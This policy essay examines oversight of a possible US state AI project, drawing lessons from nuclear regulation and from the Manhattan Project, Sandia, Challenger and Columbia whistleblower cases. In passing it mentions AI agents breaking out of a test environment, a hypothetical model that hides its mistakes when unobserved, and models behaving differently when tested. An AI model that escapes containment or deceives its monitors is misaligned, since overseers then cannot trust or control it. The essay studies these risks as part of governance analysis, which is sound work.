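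This conflict became hard to ignore in 1972, at public hearings on the systems that flood an overheating reactor core with water. Engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind its rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian nuclear power, while research and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

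Separating the agencies did not immediately change how regulators thought. The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050. The overhaul covers 47 regulations, according to a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Some of the old rules may well be too strict, but the regulator is again being asked to help the industry grow.

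The 1974 reform also left out the weapons plants. The agency that ran them kept judging their safety largely by itself until serious problems at ageing plants led Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, which could only make recommendations. Congress was willing to impose a strong regulator on private power companies but not on the government's own weapons work. A state AI project meant to beat China would be much more like the weapons plants than the power companies, so Hastings-Woodhouse is asking Congress for something it refused to do in the most similar case.

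### Safety cases that nobody can write yet

The NRC can ask a reactor designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers know roughly how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and can combine these rates to estimate how often they would all fail together. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI system that is more capable than any before it.

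Hastings-Woodhouse writes that researchers could make a stronger case by understanding a model's internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour, or by proving mathematically that it is safe. Neither method works for frontier models. Existing evaluations also tend to test for abilities far below the level that would cause a catastrophe. She wants "limit evals", which would test directly for the catastrophic ability, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. These tests would be expensive, but it would be obvious what to do about a model that passed one.

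She accepts that the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. If it became clear that researchers could not develop reliable evaluations in time, that alone should stop the project from building more capable models.

This is consistent, but it could make the plan impossible to adopt. A Congress that had funded a race against China would have to create a board that might halt the project for years. The board's members would know this, and might start accepting weak safety arguments to avoid a halt. For example, OpenAI's test environment might have seemed a sound basis for a safety case until its agents broke out of it in July 2026.

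The plan looks more workable for the next model or two, when the technical teams could still argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited or because it is monitored. These arguments get weaker as models improve, so the board would face its hardest decisions later, after it had become used to saying yes. Setting the pause thresholds before training begins would make it harder for the board to lower its standards gradually.

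### A president who removes or ignores the board

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI safety board would lack.

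The ruling was about agencies that exercise executive power, for example by issuing binding rules. Congress might still be able to protect members of a purely advisory board from being fired, though the Court left little of the old precedent in force. If so, Congress would have to choose between a board that can stop the project and one whose members are hard to fire.

Congress can still set quorum and supermajority rules, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The effect of these rules depends on what happens when a board can't vote. Work at the nuclear weapons sites continues when their safety board has no quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum when Trump fired one member in January 2025. It could not issue final decisions for nearly a year, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026).

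The law could require four votes from a five-seat AI board before a training run passes each checkpoint. A president who fired two members and didn't replace them would then stop his own project. The law would have to count all the seats, including the empty ones. If it required only two-thirds of the members present, he could leave two sympathetic people on the board and carry on. A president with a friendly Senate could still appoint five people who always say yes, but he would have to do it in public and it would take time.

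He could also tell the technical teams to ignore the vote. The board would then need help from a court, which might defer to him on national security. Congress could make the vote harder to ignore by banning federal spending on any training run the board has not approved. Officials who knowingly spend money without authority can in theory go to prison, though they are almost never prosecuted. A technical lock might be stronger. The chips could be designed not to start a large run without cryptographic approval from several board members, much like the chips Belfield describes for an international project.

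### Finding independent experts

The safety board for nuclear weapons sites can draw on a profession with agreed qualifications, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable candidates for the president. AI safety has no such qualifications, and many of the best-informed people work for the companies or might be employed by a state project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for candidates at CAISI and at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. These are small organisations, and METR has already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

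A distinguished career in machine learning shouldn't be enough to qualify someone for the board. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas tended to rate the risk differently from those who did not, so the choice of experts would partly determine how cautious the board was. A president who wanted a permissive board could fill it with eminent researchers and still satisfy a law that required expertise. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring experience in testing dangerous systems and by having the National Academy of Sciences propose the candidates.

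Former company employees would have to sell their shares, and all the members would need security clearances. They would also need their own technical staff, or they would have to rely on explanations from the people whose work they were judging. With only one project to oversee, a few dozen good people might be enough. But every expert who joined the board or its staff would be one fewer doing the safety research the board was waiting for.

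### What the companies have promised

The companies that signed the September accord are setting up some of the same functions voluntarily.

| Function | Proposed state project | Companies under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the safety measures | Government auditors, separate from the technical teams | An internal team, due by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside scrutiny | Inspectors general and Congress's auditors | An external auditor hired by the company, due by 31 December 2026 |
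| Estimating the total risk | A separate risk monitoring team | Nobody in particular |
| Oversight at the top | An expert board with legal power to block the work | A committee of independent directors, which should meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Work that must wait for approval | Each of the four checkpoints | None |

The company committees have a weaker role than the proposed board. They could learn about a problem early, since the accord covers training, but nothing requires a company to wait for its committee's approval before training or using a model. CNA reported that a committee's first meeting is only meant to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

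Company directors can dismiss the person in charge, which a government board could not do. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The formal power to stop a company therefore doesn't help much if the staff or the owners are determined to continue, and a board overseeing a state project would have the same difficulty with a determined president.

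A company could adopt most of the checkpoint system without waiting for a new law. Its directors could require the independent committee to read a safety case and vote before any large training run or internal deployment begins. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release. Extending that power to training and internal deployment would show whether a committee can make such decisions quickly and well, before a government tries to build a project around one.

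## What happened to safety advocates in earlier state programmes?

Few of the scientists and engineers who warned of dangers inside American nuclear and space programmes could vote on decisions. They could write a report, object in a meeting or leave. During the Manhattan Project and the later debate over the hydrogen bomb, they questioned whether the government should use or build a weapon at all. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and in the space shuttle programme accepted the mission but worried about accidents. The Sandia engineers got most of what they wanted after about 16 years, while the other groups failed to change the decisions they opposed.

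### The atomic bomb

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise him and President Truman on atomic energy. Its members included James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. The physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton formed its scientific advisory panel. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Historians believe that Truman met Byrnes later that day and made his decision, according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002). Others doubt that there was much left to decide. The historian Robert Norris, cited in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), thinks Truman merely chose not to override existing plans.

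The best-known objection came ten days later from a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the United States revealed the weapon, and that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

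Franck and his colleagues thought secrecy could not prevent an arms race, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. They thought a monopoly on uranium would fail too, because the Soviet Union was so large that it must have some. That left an international agreement, but they doubted that anyone would trust a country that had built an atomic bomb in secret and used it without warning. They therefore asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, to representatives of other countries.

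The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start as long as possible. In five or six years the country could have a large stockpile, while its rivals would still be guessing whether the bomb worked.

Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory and sat on the scientific panel, sent the report to Stimson through official channels. In an accompanying memo, he complained that it neglected the case for military use, including the lives this might save. Byers says the complaint was wrong and suspects that Compton wanted to blunt the report's effect, although Burr notes that Compton also urged Stimson to study it.

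Four days later, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions. The Interim Committee repeated its advice on 21 June. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

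A seat on the committee did not help much either. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy and a committee member, wrote on 27 June that the United States should give Japan a preliminary warning, but the plan stayed the same.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project in 1939, prepared a memo for Roosevelt in March 1945, and Albert Einstein wrote to ask the president to see him. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then tried to see Truman but got an appointment with Byrnes instead. Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage, so he had little interest in giving it up.

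In July Szilard turned to a petition. He had first wanted the government to avoid using the bomb at all costs, but he softened the text over several drafts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed it, and it is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test.

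People at Oak Ridge in Tennessee also signed the petition, until military authorities stopped it from circulating because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the weapon, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures. He told Teller that scientists had no business meddling in politics, although Oppenheimer himself was advising the government on how to use the bomb.

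General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through the chain of command. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton passed it to an officer named Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. On 25 July, before Groves released the petition, the army had issued the order to drop the bombs.

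Someone later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition with the signers' job titles, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Few signers continued to work on weapons after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others objected to the work. Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law but found nothing he could use.

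The scientists did not all agree with Szilard. In July 1945, Daniels polled 150 of them on five options (*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, 1945). Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The largest group, 46%, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The poll did not define the demonstration, so supporters of an attack could claim some of these votes too.

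After Germany's defeat, few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should still be building a bomb. Richard Feynman later said that in the rush to finish, he forgot to think about why he had joined. The Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems by then, so they had time to think about the consequences, but the project also needed them less.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined the project because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard Groves say at a dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat called this "a disagreeable shock" in *Rotblat Account*. By the end of that year it was clear Germany had no bomb, and he left before Christmas.

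Holdren's *Retrospective* describes Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to a description of an interview with him in the online archive Digital Commonwealth. His colleagues therefore could not learn his reasons from him, and the work continued.

Whether any of these people were right about Japan is still disputed. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the bombs, an invasion or a Soviet attack. But intercepted cables from early August 1945 show that the Japanese government could not agree on peace terms. The Franck committee's forecast of an arms race has held up much better, and Stimson could have taken it seriously without accepting the proposed demonstration.

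### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had official standing that the Chicago scientists had lacked. They sat on the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the weapons programme. They knew the relevant secrets, and the commission asked for their opinion before a major effort to build the bomb had begun.

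After the Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some officials and physicists wanted an all-out programme to build the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one in hydrogen isotopes. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October to consider the proposal. They reported that none of them was willing to endorse it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

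The General Advisory Committee's 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb put the chance of building one within five years at better than even, provided that the effort was imaginative and concerted. The committee's members were alarmed by the bomb's potential size. Once the ignition worked, a designer could make the explosion as large as the delivery vehicle allowed by adding more cheap deuterium. They expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs, and too large to hit only military targets. They also pointed out that only building and testing a design, never theoretical work, could settle whether it worked, so the government could not investigate the danger first and decide afterwards.

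Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional American commitment never to build the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought existing instruments would probably detect another country's test even without inspections, and that the American stockpile of atomic bombs could deter or punish a country that cheated. To offer the military something in return, the committee also recommended producing more nuclear material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield and continuing work on "boosters", which use a little hydrogen fuel to improve an ordinary atomic bomb.

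The commissioners split 3–2 against an all-out programme. They told Truman that they could not finally settle the question themselves, as the memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949) shows. The bomb's well-connected supporters included Teller, Lawrence, the commissioner Lewis Strauss, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy. The advisers reconsidered the question in December, and none changed his view.

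Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman for a recommendation. They met him on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes by the usual account. He asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided that the United States had no choice. The advisers had addressed this point the previous October, when they wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one and that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

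The design they had doubted proved unworkable. But Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a rival weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

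### Oppenheimer's clearance

The Atomic Energy Commission later used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In December 1953 it suspended his security clearance and sent him a letter of charges covering his former communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols, the officer who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves, signed the letter as the commission's general manager.

At the hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked Oppenheimer whether the majority opinion in the 1949 report had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer replied, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Robb also challenged Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been unanimous. Glenn Seaborg, a former member of the Franck committee, had missed the October meeting but had written beforehand that he could not conclude that the country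 should hold back.

The hearing board voted 2–1 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The commissioners upheld this by 4–1 on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract ran out. The majority cited his associations and his character, including lies he admitted telling security officers in 1943, and said they were not punishing him for his views on the hydrogen bomb. The case was therefore not simply revenge for honest advice, but government scientists could see that a confidential opinion he had given at the government's request was used as evidence against him four years later. The energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

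### Safer weapons at Sandia

Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the electrical systems that arm and fire them. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps. A Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice.

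Two months later Carl Walske, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. It had to be below one in a billion over the life of each weapon in normal storage and handling, and below one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident such as a fire or a crash. The Pentagon later acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that only just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000.

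Sandia's engineers could not check such a limit by crashing a million bombs, so they designed the bomb to meet it. They put the parts that fire the bomb behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can pass only through a switch called a strong link, which closes the circuit after it receives a long, specific pattern of pulses that a short circuit would almost never produce. They also included a weak link, a part the bomb needs to detonate, which fails at a lower temperature than the strong link. A fire should therefore disable the bomb before the barrier fails.

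Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973. New weapons would have the safer design, but thousands of older ones did not, and the 1968 limits had not forced anyone to fix them. His colleague Stan Spray showed that a scorched circuit board could conduct electricity along paths its designers had not planned. Engineers had based their earlier assurances that the old weapons were safe on the assumption that the wiring would behave as the diagrams showed, so Spray's finding undermined those assurances.

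In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president at Sandia, wrote to the general in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. He urged the government to modify or retire older nuclear weapons, giving priority to those carried by aircraft. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes the years of studies and delays that followed. The armed forces preferred to spend money on new weapons, and no old one had ever exploded by accident.

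The Air Force still kept some of these weapons on bombers standing ready for take-off. In September 1980 one of these bombers caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for about three hours while a strong wind kept the flames away from its weapons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told senators in a closed hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way. He was thinking mainly of plutonium, which a fire can spread without a nuclear explosion.

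The argument reached the public in May 1990, when The Washington Post reported on the dangers of a missile these bombers carried. In June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the Air Force to take that missile off bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists to review the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell chaired the panel. Another member, John Foster, had directed Livermore and run the Pentagon's research, so critics could hardly dismiss him as an opponent of nuclear weapons.

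The panel reported in December 1990 that only about half of the weapons had the modern electrical safety system, and recommended that all of them have it. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert the following September, and the military retired many of the older weapons. The Soviet Union was collapsing by then, so these changes were not due to the panel alone. Peurifoy, unlike Oppenheimer, kept his clearance and became a vice-president of the laboratory.

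### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that NASA planned to launch Challenger the next morning in freezing weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas, and cold rubber is slower to spring back into shape. On the coldest launch so far, when a joint was at about 53°F (12°C), an unusual amount of soot had blown past the first seal. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers six months earlier that a failed joint could kill the crew.

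In a conference call that evening, the engineers argued against launching, and Thiokol's vice-president for engineering recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F or above. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. He also had reason to question the data, because gas had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F too, so the flights with seal damage showed no clear pattern with temperature.

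Nobody on the call had compared these with the undamaged flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident did. It found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Suppose temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24:

1. There are 346,104 ways to choose seven flights out of 24.
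2. If the seven include all four cold flights, the other three come from the 20 warm ones, which can happen in 1,140 ways.
3. The chance of this pattern is 1,140/346,104, or about 1 in 300.

This would have been a strong argument for waiting, and the data already existed. But the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts.

Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. A senior executive told the engineering vice-president to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to launch Challenger while the engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. The top officials who decided to launch never heard about the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

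McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened. Thiokol removed McDonald from his job, but members of Congress protested, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he left the company.

### Columbia

The Challenger commission found that nobody had thought to include NASA's safety staff in the conference call held the night before the launch. It recommended a safety office that reported directly to the agency's head, and NASA set one up. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 showed how little authority this office had.

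On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during Columbia's launch and hit the left wing. Under the design rules, no debris should strike the shuttle, but foam had hit it so often that managers treated the damage as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. Managers cancelled the effort, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels. The shuttle broke up on 1 February as it returned, and again all seven people on board died.

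The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that damaged the shuttle's wing. The headquarters safety office did not command the shuttle programme's safety staff, whose funding came from the managers they were supposed to check. Engineers had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought that if NASA had learned of the damage early enough, it could have tried to send another shuttle to rescue the crew.

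The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent engineering authority with its own budget, the sole right to waive technical requirements, and no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA adopted a version of this and flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing another crew. That is weak evidence that the reform worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

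### Comparing the cases

| Case | What they asked for | Measurable standard | Formal authority | Timing | Outside ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | A demonstration, then published surrender terms | None | None | After the committee had advised using the bomb | None who could act in time |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | No hydrogen bomb programme | None | A legal role as advisers | Before the main effort, but after the Soviet test | None in Congress with comparable influence to McMahon |
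| Sandia, 1974–90 | Changes to older weapons, or their retirement | Limits on the chance of an accidental explosion | Designed weapons but could not recall them | Before any accidental nuclear explosion | The press, Congress and the Drell panel |
| Challenger, 1986 | No launch below 53°F | A temperature, proposed that night | NASA sought Thiokol's approval | The evening before launch | None |
| Columbia, 2003 | Pictures of the wing | A rule against debris strikes, which managers ignored | None over the mission | During the flight | Pentagon staff who could have helped, until NASA withdrew the request |

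Thiokol came closest to having a veto, because NASA wanted the company to approve the launch in writing. But the managers who controlled that approval also had to keep NASA as a satisfied customer, and they gave way in about half an hour. The engineers who understood the seals could not refuse on their own. A right to stop the work is most useful when the person who holds it can displease the person in charge without suffering for it.

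Sandia's limits were taken seriously partly because the Pentagon had accepted them in 1968, six years before Fowler's letter. Nobody could therefore accuse Peurifoy of inventing a number to win an argument, which was Mulloy's complaint about the 53°F rule. Columbia shows the risk of relying on a standard alone, since NASA had a clear rule about debris and got used to breaking it. The 1968 limits had a similar weakness while nobody was required to make old weapons meet them.

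Making a precise request probably helps safety advocates, but Thiokol's engineers made a very precise one and lost. How much the programme would have to give up may matter more. Peurifoy wanted the Air Force to keep its nuclear arsenal but fit it with better switches. The General Advisory Committee wanted Truman to give up a weapon that he feared Stalin would build. Asking a state AI project for better monitoring would resemble Peurifoy's request, while asking it to stop training its next model would be closer to the committee's.

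Warning early is not enough, since the General Advisory Committee gave its advice before the expensive work began and was still overruled. Warning late is worse, because by then people have staked their careers on the result. In March 1945, while Szilard was still trying to get his first appointment, an official asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to a memo that Byers quotes, Groves replied that flinching would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the project.

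Only the Sandia engineers had outside allies who could change the decision before a disaster, and those allies needed access to secrets. Drell's panel could check Peurifoy's claims because its members could see the classified evidence. The American public could not support Szilard because it did not know the bomb existed. But outsiders with access do not always favour caution. McMahon, for example, campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

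### What these cases cannot prove

Five famous cases cannot show how often safety advocates succeed. Historians write about disputes that ended in disaster or scandal, so they are likely to miss a manager who quietly delayed a launch because an engineer asked. They also miss false alarms. NASA would have been wrong to cancel every launch that worried somebody, and the Challenger record does not show how many of those worries were unfounded.

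The comparison also cannot establish why Sandia succeeded. Sandia had a measurable standard, outside allies, a request that left the mission intact and 16 years in which to repeat it. Any of these might explain its success, as might the end of the Cold War, and five cases are too few to separate five explanations. Because all five cases are American, they are also weak evidence of what would happen to a dissenting engineer in China.

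It is also hard to know what would have happened if the decision-makers had listened. Waiting for warmer weather would almost certainly have saved Challenger's crew that day. But nobody knows whether a demonstration would have persuaded Japan to surrender, or whether American restraint would have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The older nuclear weapons never exploded by accident, so Peurifoy's opponents could say they had been right. But people can be right to worry about a one-in-a-thousand risk even though the accident usually doesn't happen.

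### Where AI differs

AI safety staff start with some advantages over Szilard. Companies develop frontier AI in public view, and legislators, journalists and even chief executives already argue about its dangers. An AI researcher can therefore find an ally without revealing a secret project. A state project with strict secrecy could remove much of this advantage. An AI system might also be easier to fix than a stockpile of bombs. Sandia needed the military to take weapons out of service one by one, while a developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours if nobody else has the weights.

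Technical standards are harder to write for AI. Engineers can measure how an O-ring's rubber behaves in the cold without the test improving its performance, whereas a model might perform better because someone is testing it. Sandia could also base its design on simple physical facts, such as the temperature at which a part fails. AI researchers do not yet have an equivalent of the weak link, which would be a component that reliably disables a model before its other safeguards fail.

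Restraint between rivals is also harder to verify for AI than for the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test, unlike a training run, leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect from a distance. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its chips are training a more dangerous model or serving customers.

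## Which channels and legal protections do safety staff have?

Safety staff in a US government programme can take a concern to a manager, a dissent channel, an inspector general or Congress. None of these routes automatically stops the work during the review. Federal law forbids most forms of retaliation against people who use them properly, but its protection is weakest for intelligence staff and for anyone who loses a security clearance.

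In the earlier example, an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes when nobody seems to be checking. Suppose the project is about to let staff use the model to write code for its successor. Nobody has broken a law, but she thinks this is unsafe, while her colleagues expect the monitoring to catch any problem.

### Telling a manager

The evaluator would normally start with her line manager, who could order more tests the same day. The NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator, expects conversations like this to settle most technical disputes, but it doesn't require a record of them, and the manager may have a deadline.

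The law protects a civil servant who tells her own supervisor about a danger. Courts had ruled otherwise, but Congress overrode those rulings in 2012. She must show that her report contributed to the agency's action against her. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without her report.

Auditors and other employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing have a harder time getting protection. If they report wrongdoing in the normal course of their work, they must prove that the agency acted in reprisal. It is unclear whether this rule applies to evaluators, since a flaw in a model isn't wrongdoing.

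### The NRC's process for settling disputes

A dissent channel is an official route by which staff can object to a decision and receive an answer. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from those meant to resolve it. She wants a state AI project to have the second kind, and thinks the NRC's "differing professional opinion" process may be the best example. It works as follows under a directive from the NRC (2023):

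1. An employee or contractor discusses the disagreement with the managers concerned, unless something prevents it.
2. She submits a form that explains which agency position she disputes, why, how urgent the matter is and what could happen if the agency ignores her. To keep her name confidential, she can ask a manager to submit it as her surrogate.
3. The programme's manager has 10 working days to check that the case qualifies, and may spend another 10 looking for a quick settlement.
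4. The agency takes up to 10 working days to appoint a panel, normally of three people. One comes from the submitter's own list of candidates, if she provides one. Panel members should have no authority over her and, as far as possible, no part in the decision she disputes.
5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, investigates, and reports within 75 working days.
6. A senior manager then has 30 working days to give her a written decision with reasons. The panel's conclusions do not bind him.
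7. If she is an employee, she has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if her case concerns an office that reports to them. Their decision is final. Contractors cannot appeal.

These time limits are goals that add up to 135 working days, or about six months, for the first decision. An appeal should take another 77 working days. Including the time allowed for filing the appeal, the whole process could last ten and a half months. Reactors run for decades, so a nuclear regulator can often wait that long. An AI project would probably have deployed the model and trained its successor by then.

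Submitting a differing professional opinion at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not suspend the disputed decision, and the employee who submits it must still do any work the decision requires. Managers are supposed to act sooner if the case looks urgent. The process covers only settled positions, so employees who object to a draft use a companion procedure called non-concurrence. An AI project would need both procedures, and the one for drafts would matter more because deploying a model is harder to undo than postponing its deployment.

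Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency disagreed and rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed his objection. In a 2017 case about requests from a plant's owner, the senior manager decided on 28 June, just over three weeks after the panel reported on 5 June, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*.

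The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complains that submitters can nominate only one panel member, so their sympathisers can never form a majority. This complaint seems unfair to the NRC, since the panel is supposed to be mostly people with no stake in the result. The bigger problem is that the deciding manager normally runs the office that took the disputed position. A state AI project could avoid this by sending appeals to its independent safety board.

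A few cases can't show how often the process changes a decision, and a success rate would miss disputes that managers settled early to avoid a panel. Fear of retaliation has also kept some people from using dissent channels. The NRC revised its directive partly in response to a 2018 internal study of reprisals.

### The State Department's channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Employees can use it to send messages objecting to a foreign policy. The department's planning staff show each message to senior officials, and the employee should receive a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department's leaders have to listen, but they don't have to appoint a panel or settle the dispute.

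In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. About 1,000 people signed a 2017 message against Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they could "get with the program" or go. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The warning reached the secretary of state, but Kabul fell about a month later.

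A channel like this makes sense for foreign policy, where elected leaders have the right to disagree with their diplomats. But the evaluator's dispute is partly technical. A panel could test whether the monitoring catches the model's hidden mistakes, while a reply from a senior official would not settle that question.

### The inspector general

An inspector general can investigate the project and usually keep the evaluator's name confidential. This would be a good route if someone had altered her test results or lied to the safety board, but a poor one for a disagreement about how much risk to accept, because an inspector general cannot order the project to stop.

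Inspectors general have also become less secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Defense, Energy and State departments. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. Later that month Hegseth promised "no more anonymous complaints" in the Pentagon's system. An evaluator on a military AI project might reasonably wonder how strongly its inspector general would resist a president who wanted the model deployed.

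### A congressional committee

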